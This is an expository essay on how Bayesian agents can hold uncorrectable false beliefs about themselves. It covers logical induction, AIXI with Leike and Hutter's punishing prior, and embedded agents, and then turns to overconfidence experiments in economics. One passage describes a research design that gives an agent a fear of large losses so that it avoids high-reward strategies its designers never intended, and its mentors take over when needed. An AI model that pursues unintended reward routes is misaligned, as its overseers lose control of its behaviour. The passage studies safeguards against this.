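In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020) call an agent's opinions deceptive when they converge to certainty in a falsehood. They point out that this happens with probability 1 in Elga's own example. Having doubted itself earlier doesn't help the agent once it is certain, because it will bet on a false certainty exactly as it would on a true one.

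Nielsen and Stewart extended Elga's idea by showing that some agents give positive probability to *every* typical set of failures. One such agent mixes an ordinary prior, weighted 90%, with a prior that gives probability 1 to every typical set, weighted 10%. Gong and colleagues consider the hypothesis that this agent's running hit rate will swing between nearly 0% and nearly 100% forever. The agent initially gives this hypothesis a probability of 10%. On every endless record except one, it eventually becomes certain that the hypothesis is false, and it expects to leave the exceptional record sooner or later. So it gives a probability of 10% to becoming certain of something false.

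Nielsen and Stewart also describe agents that assign ordinary probabilities to finite records but are certain from the start that the swings will occur. No evidence can change that belief. Giving up countable additivity therefore allows an agent to doubt itself, but in these examples the doubt doesn't help it learn. The agent waiting for a breakthrough avoids false certainty only because it never reaches a conclusion.

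### Can an agent believe that it is usually wrong?

An agent that is certain of reaching the truth eventually can still doubt its present opinions. *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains that even this doubt can look incoherent, because the agent has to use its judgement to conclude that its judgement is bad. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish between an agent learning that it is *unreliable*, meaning that its opinions don't track the truth well, and learning that it is *anti-reliable*, meaning that they tend to be wrong.

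Suppose the program predicts every evening whether tomorrow's demand will be above the median. If it learns that it has been right half the time, it should conclude that its predictions are uninformative and lower its confidence to 50%. If it learns that it has been wrong 80% of the time, its predictions are informative, and it should become 80% confident of the opposite. After this correction, it no longer expects to be wrong.

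A short calculation shows why a coherent agent that knows its own probabilities can't be sure that it is an anti-expert. Let x be the program's probability for some claim p. Count the program as wrong if it gives p at least 50% and p is false, or if it gives p less than 50% and p is true. If x is at least 50%, being wrong is the same as p being false, which has probability 1 − x. If x is below 50%, being wrong is the same as p being true, which has probability x. In either case:

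P(I am wrong about p) = the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is at most 1/2

A program that is 90% confident of an answer must give itself a 10% chance of being wrong about it.

The program can have more doubt about a large set of answers. Suppose it answers 100 questions and is 90% confident of each answer. It should expect ten to be wrong, so it can assign at most a 20% probability to at least half being wrong. A higher probability would raise the expected number above ten. It would reach 20% if it thought there was a 20% chance that its method was broken and exactly half its answers were wrong, and an 80% chance that they were all right. Egan and Elga prove similar limits on how far an agent can reasonably consider itself mistaken about a subject.

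The limit becomes uncomfortable if someone can exploit the program's corrections. Suppose a grid operator waits for the program's final opinion and then makes demand do the opposite. If the program settles on high demand, it should expect low demand, and if it switches to low, it should expect high. If the program knows its own opinion and is certain that the operator will succeed, it has no coherent opinion to settle on. To stay coherent, it must doubt that the operator will succeed, however often the operator has succeeded before.

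Bommarito (2010) replies in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* that real people can rationally consider themselves anti-experts, and describes cases where doing so makes them more rational. The calculation requires self-knowledge that people often lack. Suppose the program assigns high demand a probability of 90% but mistakenly believes that it assigns less than 50%. It will then be 90% sure that it is wrong about demand. Someone who doesn't know how confident they are could be in the same position.

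### Self-trust in logic

Formal logic sets a stricter limit on self-trust. Kurt Gödel showed how to code statements about proofs as statements about numbers, so the axioms of arithmetic can be used to reason about what follows from them. But if the axioms are consistent, they can't be used to prove their own trustworthiness, meaning that for every statement P, if P can be proved from the axioms, then P is true.

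Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system of this kind can prove "if this system proves P, then P" only for statements P that it already proves. His result follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

1. Add "not P" to S as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that S does not prove P.
2. S fails to prove P exactly when adding "not P" creates no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency.
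3. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. So "not P" contradicts the axioms of S, which means that S proves P.

Now let P be "0 = 1". A consistent system does not prove this, so by Löb's theorem it also cannot prove "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". It therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. A stronger system can sometimes prove this about a weaker one, as set theory does for ordinary arithmetic, but the same question then arises about the stronger system.

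This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem. A standard Bayesian agent is certain of every logical truth from the start and expects to learn only how a record will turn out. An agent with limited computing time is also unsure about logical and arithmetical facts it hasn't yet worked out, such as the trillionth digit of some number. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues designed a method by which such an agent can come to trust its later opinions (*Logical Induction*, 2016).

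A *logical inductor* is an agent that gives every mathematical statement a probability each day and treats it as the price of a share worth $1 if the statement is true. It sets these prices so that no efficient program trading the shares can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

Suppose the inductor gives a statement a 60% probability, conditional on its own later probability for that statement being above 80%. A trader could buy a bet on the statement for 60 cents, refundable if the condition fails. If the price later rose above 80 cents, the trader could sell at a profit. Repeating this on one statement after another would earn unlimited profits, so the inductor must eventually close such gaps. In the long run, its probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability being above 80%, is at least about 80%, though it may still be badly wrong on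 any particular day.

The inductor's confidence in its axioms is also limited. If they are consistent, it becomes nearly certain that no proof of up to a million steps, or of any other length a computer could calculate, leads to a contradiction. But the probability it assigns to there being no contradiction at all stays below 1, even in the limit.

A logical inductor can handle even a statement designed to make it an anti-expert, such as "today the inductor gives this statement a probability below 80%". Traders would profit by buying the statement if the inductor's probability were clearly below 80%, since the statement would then be true, and by selling it if the probability were clearly above. Over a series of such statements, one for each day, the inductor's probability approaches 80%. The inductor knows its own probabilities only approximately, so it can't tell which side of 80% it is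 on.

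## What happens when the belief decides what the agent tries?

The convergence theorem assumes that the agent's actions don't affect its record. But an agent that acts determines part of what goes into its record, so a belief about actions it never takes can last forever.

### Learning only from one's own actions

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a formal ideal of intelligence, which no computer could run exactly. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know what environment it is in, so it starts with a *universal prior*, which gives some probability to every environment that a computer could simulate. In the usual version, each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves that environment's prior probability. AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected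 future reward, giving less weight to later rewards.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, although another agent may do better in a particular environment.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's prior gives it some probability. The merging theorem then implies that AIXI's forecasts come to match what happens while it follows its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls this on-policy convergence. It does not extend to forecasts about actions the policy never takes.

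Suppose the forecasting program earns 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and averages 0.33 a day because it is really guessing. Each evening it could instead publish a fallback method's forecast, which would earn 0.60 on average. If it always publishes its own forecasts, it will learn that they earn 0.33. But its results would be equally probable whether the fallback earned 0.60 or nothing, so its estimate of the fallback never changes.

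### A prior that punishes every deviation

Leike and Hutter formalized this gap in a theorem. For any policy π that a computer can carry out, any universal prior ξ, and any small ε > 0, there is another universal prior ξ′ under which π's next action is the only optimal one, as long as the agent has followed π so far and expects a reward of more than ε from continuing to follow it. Expected reward here is a weighted average of all future rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1.

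The proof starts by building an environment, ν. While the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. Once the agent deviates, ν produces blank observations and rewards of 0 forever. Because π is computable, a computer can check whether the agent has deviated, so ν is one of the environments AIXI considers.

The next step mixes ν with the original prior:

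ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. Only their ratio of 1 to ε matters here. The new prior is still universal, because ξ gives some probability to every computable environment and ξ′ includes ξ.

Now let h be any history in which the agent has followed π. Both parts of the mixture give h the same probability, so ν(h) = ξ(h), and Bayes' rule gives:

P(ν | h) = ½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

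The history cancels out, so if ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure it is in the punishing environment both at the start and after a million steps.

The last step compares the two choices. Following π has the same expected reward, V, under both parts of the mixture. Deviating brings nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ:

- expected reward from following π: at least V
- expected reward from deviating: at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε

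With ε = 0.01, deviating is worth at most 0.0099. The agent therefore follows π whenever V is above 0.01, which completes the proof.

Suppose the forecasting program has this prior, and π is the policy of always publishing its own forecasts. Continuing has an expected value of 0.33. Switching permanently to the fallback has an expected value of 0.0099 × 0.60, or about 0.006, even if the program knows that an unpunished fallback would earn 0.60. Using the fallback for a single evening would settle whether ν is true, because ν rules out any reward above zero after a deviation from π. Good's proof that free evidence never lowers expected value doesn't apply, because the program assigns 99% probability to losing all its future reward if it runs this test.

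The agent may abandon π if π's prospects become bad enough. If continuing were worth only 0.005, the program would try the fallback, which has an expected value of 0.006. It would get a reward, see that ν was false, and behave from then on like an agent with the original prior. If continuing were worth 0.008, the program would keep following π, even though 0.008 is below ε. The theorem guarantees that the agent follows π while continuing is worth more than ε, but below ε it allows either outcome.

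The belief that survives is about how the world would respond to the agent, not about the agent's ability. The program can discover that it is a guesser and still keep publishing its guesses. The belief becomes a self-hypothesis only when read as "this is the way I must act". The agent also has no counterevidence to explain away, because it never collects any.

### What the theorem did to AIXI's claims

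Because π can be any computable policy, a suitable prior can make AIXI imitate almost any behavior. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's expected reward can come within any chosen margin of π's in every environment, including environments that no computer could simulate. Later rewards count for less, so the first k steps, for some k, account for nearly all of the total. There are only finitely many histories of up to k steps, and π's expected future reward is above zero after each of them. If ε is smaller than all of these expected rewards, the agent keeps following π throughout those k steps.

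If the agent cares about only a fixed number of steps, the policy needn't be computable, because a finite table can list all its actions. In that case, every policy has a universal prior under which the policy's actions are the only optimal ones for the agent's whole lifetime.

Such an agent can do worse than chance. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 for each wrong one, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the corresponding prior earns a third of the maximum reward, while an agent that tossed a coin would earn half. With slot machines, a similar prior can keep the agent playing any given machine, as long as that machine's average payout is above zero.

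These results undermined two claims that AIXI is optimal. The first concerns a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. With different priors, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

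The second claim was that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is true, but Leike and Hutter prove that it is true of every policy. Any rival to a given policy chooses a different action after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and 0 forever if it takes the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well in every environment.

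Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its behaviour depends on the prior. This does not contradict the statement in *From AGI to ASI*, which is only that AIXI achieves the highest expected reward under a given prior.

### How artificial is the prior?

Leike and Hutter call their prior unnatural, and nobody would choose it by accident, but "natural" is hard to define. A universal prior depends on the choice of *universal Turing machine*, roughly the programming language that determines the length of each environment's program. Meulemans and colleagues note that one can choose a machine for which the usual preference for short programs produces the punishing prior.

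The choice of machine matters little for an agent that only predicts. By an *invariance theorem*, changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program for any sequence by at most a fixed number of bits. If the machine makes the right hypothesis seven bits longer, its prior odds against a rival may fall by a factor of 128, but seven observations, each favoring it by a Bayes factor of 2, offset this. No such theorem is possible for AIXI, because its actions may prevent it from ever making those observations.

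One might require the chosen machine and an ordinary one to imitate each other with short programs. With ε = 0.01, the Leike–Hutter machine needs only seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The ordinary machine needs a description of π to imitate the Leike–Hutter machine, but that description is short if π is "do nothing". The test also still requires someone to choose the ordinary machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid such a choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but found that no stable set of weights exists.

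An ordinary universal prior also gives some probability to environments that punish deviations from a particular policy, and following that policy doesn't make them less probable relative to otherwise identical environments without the punishment. But the prior also includes equally simple environments that reward deviations. The Leike–Hutter prior is artificial because it so heavily favours environments that punish them. Insufficient exploration is a more general problem. Laurent Orseau had already shown in 2010 that AIXI does not eventually learn to act optimally in every computable environment.

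Leike and Hutter's other bad prior, the *indifference prior*, looks more contrived. It makes an agent with a fixed lifetime expect an unknown series of coin tosses to scramble its actions before they reach the environment. The agent believes each possible action is equally likely to arrive whatever it chooses, so every policy has the same expected reward. The prior works only for the lifetime it was designed for. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from acting at all.

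The forecasting program's policy earns 0.33. If a fallback would earn 0.60 when unpunished, the program won't try it if it puts the probability of permanent punishment above about 45%. A probability as high as 99% is needed only to protect policies that earn almost nothing.

The agent needn't be universal either. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, simulated a Bayesian agent with a much smaller set of hypotheses in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid. One square gave a reward of 100 points three times out of four. The agent began in a corner, believing that the squares next to it were probably traps that would take away 5 points per step forever. It lost 1 point for each step it waited. The maze contained no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation and collected no positive rewards.

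The threat has to be permanent, or nearly so. Leike and Hutter point out an exception for a class of environments in which no action has irreversible effects. A Bayesian agent that considers only such environments, and looks further and further ahead as time goes on, eventually acts optimally. Its prior can't include a punishment that lasts forever, and the loss from a temporary one becomes small compared with the future it is planning for.

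*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) deliberately gives an agent a similar fear. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a large loss is possible. Suppose it expects 0.9 per step from familiar behaviour, and believes a new scheme has a 99.8% chance of earning 1 per step and a 0.2% chance of earning −99. The scheme's expected reward is only 0.80 per step, so the agent rejects it. This makes the agent avoid strategies that would earn high rewards in ways its designers never intended.

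Ebtekar and Cohen study an agent whose trusted mentors take over at random intervals that grow longer over time, and whenever the agent's expected reward falls too low. They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that its own plans never trigger a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has triggered it. Unlike the Leike–Hutter prior, this design gives the agent evidence about actions it would otherwise have avoided, but the agent is only as safe as its mentors.

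### Agents that include themselves in the world

AIXI can't believe "this is the way I must act", because its hypotheses describe only its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen without thinking the game is simulating them. AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses leave out worlds that contain another AIXI.

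Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant of AIXI called Self-AIXI in 2023. It has a second prior, over the policies it might be running, so it has hypotheses about itself that are separate from its hypotheses about the world. It uses this prior to predict its own future actions, then picks the best next action given those predictions instead of planning the whole future. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will finally follow.

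Meulemans and colleagues instead describe *embedded* agents, which have a single prior over *universes*, each of which includes both the agent and its surroundings. Such an agent treats its own actions as evidence about which universe it is in, and this can protect a belief about its ability from contrary evidence.

Suppose the forecasting program considers two universes equally likely. In one, its designers knew it was accurate and made it bold, so it publishes its own forecasts on 90% of days. In the other, they knew it was guessing and made it cautious, so it publishes them on only 10% of days. The program is nine times as likely to publish its own forecast in the first universe, so choosing to publish is enough to raise its belief in its accuracy from 50% to 90%. It then expects its forecast to earn 0.75, which beats the fallback's 0.60. If it hadn't counted its choice as evidence, it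 would have expected 0.57 and used the fallback.

Suppose the program is in fact guessing, publishes its own forecasts for ten days, and gets three right. The results multiply the odds that it is accurate by about 0.003, but its ten choices multiply them by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The program ends up giving odds of about ten million to one that it is accurate.

The program goes wrong because neither universe it considers contains a bold program that guesses. If it had given such a universe a 1% probability, taken equally from the other two, then after the same ten days it would have been only 13% sure of its accuracy. Meulemans and colleagues rule out lasting errors of this kind by requiring a *grain of truth*, meaning that the prior gives some probability to the agent's actual universe, including how the agent makes its choices.

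This condition is hard to meet because the agent's choices depend on its set of hypotheses. Adding a correct description of those choices to the set may change the choices and make the description wrong. Meulemans and colleagues solve this by proving that there is a predictor that can make consistent predictions about programs that consult it.

Wyeth and Hutter study an agent without this guarantee, called joint AIXI, which applies a universal prior to its actions and observations together. They prove that for some sequences of actions, it never reliably learns to predict an environment that returns each action as the next reward. But an adversary would have to choose those actions, and it is not known whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself.

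Embedded agents must also avoid certainty about their own actions. Such an agent predicts the result of an action by dividing the probability of the history with that action and result by the probability of the history with that action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, both probabilities are zero and the prediction is undefined. An agent certain of "this is the way I must act" would therefore have no predictions about other actions to compare with its chosen one. Meulemans and colleagues require the agent to give every action a nonzero probability, which they call a *grain of uncertainty*.

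An agent can give an action some probability without ever trying it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs must be accurate about what actually happens, but they can be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently. For AIXI, the paper mentions added exploration as a remedy.

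## What does an agent learn if it cannot doubt its own ability?

An agent with the Leike–Hutter prior keeps its false belief because it never tries anything new. An agent that changes its behaviour after every result can also go wrong if it is certain of an ability it doesn't have. It has to blame each disappointing result on something else, and then acts on that explanation.

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) model such an agent in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*. The agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees the resulting output, which depends on the action, the agent's ability, an outside factor and random noise. The agent doesn't know the outside factor, so it learns about it by Bayes' rule and each time takes the action that looks best. But it is certain that its ability is higher than it really is. Economists say such an agent has a *misspecified model*, a set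 of hypotheses that leaves out the truth.

### A manager who blames the team

One of their examples is a manager who is disappointed by a team's results. Suppose that the manager decides how much freedom to give the team, and that output follows this formula, apart from noise:

output = manager's ability + team's skill − (freedom − team's skill)²

The last term is the output lost when the team has too much or too little freedom. Skilled teams do best with a lot of freedom, and weak ones with close supervision. The example is a special case of a model that Heidhues and colleagues analyse, in which output is ability plus the outside factor, minus a loss that grows with the mismatch between the action and the factor. They require each extra unit of mismatch to reduce output by less than one unit. A squared loss meets this condition only for mismatches below 0.5, which holds here because the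 mismatches never exceed 0.4.

The manager's ability and the team's skill are both 1, but the manager is certain that their own ability is 1.24. The manager starts with the right opinion of the team, gives it a freedom of 1 and expects an output of 2.24. Average output is 2.00. Since the manager can't doubt their own ability, they look for a team skill that would explain this result, and find 0.80, because 1.24 + 0.80 − (1 − 0.80)² = 2.00.

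If company rules fixed the team's freedom at 1, the error would stop growing. The manager would underrate the team by 0.20 but predict its output correctly, and output would stay at 2.00. But a manager who can act on the new belief cuts the team's freedom to 0.80. That lowers output to 1.96, below the 2.04 the manager expected, so the team now looks even worse to the manager. In the table, each round lasts long enough for the noise to average out.

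| Round | Freedom given | Output expected | Actual output | New belief about the team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.96 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.97 | 1.92 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.93 | 1.90 | 0.66 |
| In the long run | 0.60 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 0.60 |

The error about the team grows from 0.20 to 0.27, 0.31 and 0.34, and approaches 0.40. Output falls by 0.16 in total, although the team's quality has not changed. Heidhues and colleagues call this *self-defeating learning*. They prove that, under some conditions on how output depends on the action and the outside factor, the agent's beliefs settle at such a point with probability 1.

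They compare it to what the management writers Manzoni and Barsoux call the "set-up-to-fail syndrome", in which a manager responds to a subordinate's poor results with more control and duller tasks. In that case the subordinate also loses motivation, which makes the manager's low opinion partly true, but the model doesn't depend on this effect.

Once the manager's beliefs have settled, the team's output no longer surprises them. Heidhues and colleagues show that even in an endless record, the differences between actual and expected output would look exactly like the random noise the manager expects. This is true only because the manager has stopped varying the team's freedom. If the manager were occasionally made to set it back to 1, they would expect an output of 1.68 and get 2.00. No single level of team skill could explain both that result and the usual 1.84.

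### When the error stays small

Heidhues and colleagues prove that an overconfident agent of this kind ends up further from the truth when its mistakes destroy more output, although one might expect larger losses to make people learn more accurately. The manager has to blame the team both for output falling short of the manager's overconfident expectations and for the output that the manager's own mistakes destroy.

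The table below compares a manager who overrates their ability by 0.24 with one who underrates it by 0.24, assuming that each unit of mismatch reduces output by a fixed amount.

| Cost per unit of mismatch | Overconfident manager's error about the team | Output lost | Underconfident manager's error about the team | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
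| 0.9 | 2.40 | 2.16 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Underconfidence does much less harm because the agent's mistakes push its belief about the team back towards the truth. With the squared loss, a manager who is certain that their ability is 0.76 at first sees better output than they expected and concludes that the team's skill is 1.40. They give the team too much freedom, output falls, and they lower their estimate to 1.15. After a few smaller swings the estimate settles at 1.20, and output is only 0.04 below its best. In this form of the model, the loss is always smaller than the underconfidence. A manager who underrates their ability by 0.24 and overrates the team expects output to be at most 0.24 below the best possible. If the loss were bigger, they would lower their estimate of the team.

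Overconfidence can be harmless too. Suppose the manager chooses only how hard to work, and the best choice depends on the total of their own ability and the team's skill. If output depends only on that total and the manager's effort, a manager who overrates their ability by 0.24 will come to underrate the team by 0.24. The two errors cancel, so the manager still chooses the right effort. Learning becomes self-defeating when the best action depends on ability and the outside factor (here, the team's skill) in opposite ways, or depends much less on ability than on the outside factor.

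Other economists have argued that overconfidence can help people by making them work harder, if effort achieves more for more capable people. Heidhues and colleagues reply that when ability has little or no effect on what effort achieves, an overconfident person will eventually conclude that effort isn't worthwhile and work less.

Their model also predicts that overconfident people may give up too soon. Suppose the manager could move to another job that is sure to produce 1.95. A realistic manager would stay, since the present job produces 2.00. The overconfident one first expects 2.24, but after three rounds expects only 1.93 and leaves. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that such people will then look for another task that depends on their ability. They also suggest that this may help the overconfidence last, because each new task gives these people something new to blame.

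Society as a whole can also hold the false certainty, as in Echenique and Li's *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025). In their model, a market rewards a worker according to its estimate of the worker's ability, but society's belief about ability is fixed and inaccurate. This distorts what people learn about the productivity of effort, and therefore how hard the worker tries and how an evaluator chooses to assess the results.

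### Testing the spiral in the laboratory

The model makes three predictions that an experiment can check: overconfident people will underrate the outside factor, their error will grow as they act on it, and their opinion of themselves will not change.

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested all of this on 171 men, mostly students in Bonn. The men took an intelligence test and, a week later, made choices that revealed how highly they thought they had ranked. Then, in each of six rounds, they had four guesses at a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. After each guess, a man saw a payoff, which was higher if he had ranked well on the test, if the hidden number was high, and if his guess was close to it. He also had tables showing which combinations of rank and hidden number fitted the payoff. A man who overrated his rank would expect too high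 a payoff and could explain the shortfall by supposing that the number was low.

Most of them seem to have done that. Seventy-nine men overrated their rank, by about 30 percentiles on average. The instructions told everyone to guess zero first. On average, the overconfident men's second guess was 3.7 below the hidden number, their third 4.2 below and their fourth 4.5 below.

In half of the rounds, the later payoffs on the screen still depended on the first guess, so they brought no new information. The overconfident men's average error in those rounds fell from 3.1 to 2.7 and did not grow again. This comparison makes it unlikely that the result arose because the men lowered their guesses whenever they had to guess again, or because weaker performers were worse at the arithmetic. The 79 men who underrated themselves guessed 3.1 too high at first but only 1.6 too high by the fourth guess, as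 the model predicts.

The overconfident men's errors were about 40% smaller than the model predicted, probably because some of them revised their opinion of themselves. The group's average overestimate fell from 29 to 17 percentiles during the experiment, although almost 80% of the men were still overconfident at the end.

Götte and Kozakiewicz also ran the task with about 150 other men, using another person's test rank in the payoff formula. Men who overrated that person made the same kind of mistake, so pride isn't necessary for it. But the last guess was off by 1.1 more on average when the rank was the man's own. Overconfident men were also less likely to reach the right opinion of their own rank (18%) than of the other person's (27%). But among underconfident men, 30% corrected their opinion of themselves and 18% corrected their opinion of the other person. They readily accepted good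 news about themselves, unlike people who show cognitive immunisation.

In *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, Özyılmaz (2023) gave people far more feedback and got a different result. The 128 participants took a short intelligence test and estimated the probability that they ranked in each fifth of the group. Forty-two gave zero probability to their true fifth and to every lower one, which is close to the certainty that the model assumes. Everyone then managed a project of unknown quality for 1,000 periods, choosing an investment between 0 and 100. The best investment equaled the project's quality. Participants received good or bad reports on their profits and had a calculator that did the Bayesian arithmetic for whatever ability they claimed.

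By the end, the overconfident participants were investing about 42 on average, when they should have been investing 53. This fits the prediction that overconfident people become too pessimistic about outside factors, although a Bayesian with their initial beliefs would have invested even less, about 36.

It is less clear whether acting on this pessimism made it worse. Some participants received reports that depended on their own investments. The others' reports assumed a constant investment of 100, so a bad choice could not produce more bad news. The model predicts that the first group will invest less. Halfway through, overconfident participants in the first group invested 7.7 points less than those in the second, but by the last decision they were investing 1.6 points more. With only 42 overconfident people, either difference could be due to chance, and the experiment could easily have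 missed a real effect of several points.

Özyılmaz offers another explanation, that ample feedback weakened the false belief about ability. After 1,000 periods, 22% of the overconfident participants gave some probability to the fifth they were really in. A coherent agent can never raise a probability from zero, so these participants either gave up their original set of hypotheses or had only meant "very unlikely" by zero. Self-beliefs seemed to improve more among people whose own investments produced the feedback. That would explain why their choices got no worse, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

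*How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals* (Marray, Krishna and Tang, 2020) found no spiral either. Its 189 online participants took five short reasoning tests, scored by a computer that rejected half of all correct answers. Participants knew that it rejected a fixed share, but not what share. After each test, they bid for the chance to take another one with fair marking. The researchers used each bid to estimate how many questions the person expected to answer correctly. They then divided the marks the person had just received by that number to estimate what share of correct answers the person thought the computer accepted.

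After the first test, overconfident people apparently thought that the marker accepted 31% of correct answers, while everyone else thought it accepted 76%. It actually accepted 50%. After the fifth test, the figures were 31% and 72%. Overconfident people therefore had a lower opinion of the marker from the start, and their opinion did not get any lower. The same was true of the 90 overconfident people who seemed not to have changed their minds about their own ability.

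This is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. Anyone who expected a high score would bid more, so the researchers' calculation would automatically assign them a low opinion of the marker. The model also predicts a spiral only if people respond to a harsh marker by trying less. At five cents a mark, participants may not have varied their effort much, in which case the model predicts one early drop and no further decline, as with the manager who cannot change the team's freedom.

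*Misguided Effort* (2025), by Christoph Drobner and Yeşim Orhun, describes a larger experiment that looked at effort directly, using a simulated labour market in which chance or relative performance determined people's earnings. According to Drobner's dissertation, *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence* (2025), the sample was 2,011 people in the United States. They saw their first earnings, judged how well effort paid, and then decided how hard to work. According to UniDistance's summary of the project, *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence*, overconfident participants blamed poor earnings on low returns to effort and worked less, while underconfident ones made the opposite mistake.

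Overconfidence could also affect effort by changing people's motivation. Drobner and Orhun (2023), in *The Dark Side of Overconfidence*, therefore designed the experiment so that beliefs about ability could affect effort only through what people concluded about the outside factor. The experiment had only two periods, so it could test the first step of the spiral but not whether the error keeps growing. The small number of periods may also explain why underconfidence caused problems here, since in the model an underconfident agent needs further results to correct its first mistake.

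### Agents that can doubt themselves

Heidhues and colleagues treat the agent's certainty as a simple stand-in for whatever keeps people overconfident. In an extension of the model, the agent starts out unsure of its ability but judges its own contribution too favourably. People often do this. When researchers ask married couples what share of the household chores each does, the answers usually add up to more than 100%. If the manager overstates the gap between their own contribution and the team's by 0.48, they eventually become certain of an ability that is 0.24 too high, and their belief about the team ends up exactly where it did before.

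Evidence that people resist bad news about themselves is mixed. Of the nine economics experiments Drobner lists, two found that people gave more weight to good news, two found that they gave more weight to bad news, and five found no difference. He suspected that the result depends on whether people expect to learn the truth soon. In his experiment with 200 people, those who thought they would never learn their true rank on an intelligence test gave more weight to good news, while those who knew they were about to learn it did not.

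In a second experiment, run with Sebastian Goerg, 419 people each read an article saying either that intelligence tests predict success in life or that they are unreliable. Only the group told that the tests predict success favoured good news on average. Participants who received more bad news also played down the importance of the test. These results suggest that the model's assumption of a fixed self-belief is most realistic when the ability matters to people and nobody is about to tell them how much of it they have.

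An agent can also make self-serving judgements without resisting bad news. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2016), in *It's not my fault! Ego, excuses and perseverance*, study someone who is unsure about both their ability and their environment, but starts out too confident in their ability. This person attributes success too much to merit and too little to circumstances, and failure too much to circumstances and too little to a lack of ability.

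For example, suppose an able employee in a suitable workplace succeeds at 90% of tasks. If only the employee is able or only the workplace is suitable, the rate is 50%, and if neither is true, it is 10%. Half of all workplaces are suitable. One employee is 90% sure of being able and another is 50% sure, and each then attempts one task.

| | 90% sure of being able | 50% sure of being able |
|---|---|---|
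| Belief that the workplace is suitable, after a success | 65% | 70% |
| Belief that the workplace is suitable, after a failure | 21% | 30% |
| Gain in the chance of success from moving, after a failure | 12 points | 8 points |

Both employees follow Bayes' rule, but the more confident one gives the workplace less credit for a success and more blame for a failure. If moving is worthwhile only for a gain of at least ten points, the more confident employee leaves after one failure and the other stays. This matches Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's conclusion that overconfident people drop out too early and switch too easily between environments.

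Some of these errors can last forever if the employees stay where they are. Suppose the confident employee is not able, but the workplace is suitable. They will succeed at half of their tasks, the same rate as an able person in an unsuitable workplace. However long they stay, they will remain 90% sure that they are able and become 90% sure that the workplace is unsuitable. But their belief about the workplace gives them a reason to leave, and if they move to one that is actually unsuitable, their success rate will drop to 10% and they will discover the truth.

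An able person who is 90% sure of *not* being able can get stuck more easily. In an unsuitable workplace they too succeed half of the time, but they conclude that the workplace must be suitable. They see no reason to leave, so they don't get the evidence that would correct them.

Changing environments might cure overconfidence, although Heidhues and colleagues expected it to prolong it. In *Misguided Inference and Asymmetric Correction*, Drobner and Orhun (2026) registered a relevant experiment in August. They expect overconfident people to choose environments where they think ability matters more, and therefore to correct their beliefs about themselves more than underconfident people do.

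Lemoine (2024), in *Rationally misplaced confidence*, shows that agents can stay over- or underconfident even if they learn fully rationally. In his model, effort and ability are complementary, so ability makes more difference to people who try harder. People who think they are able therefore work harder, which changes how much they can learn about their ability from their results.

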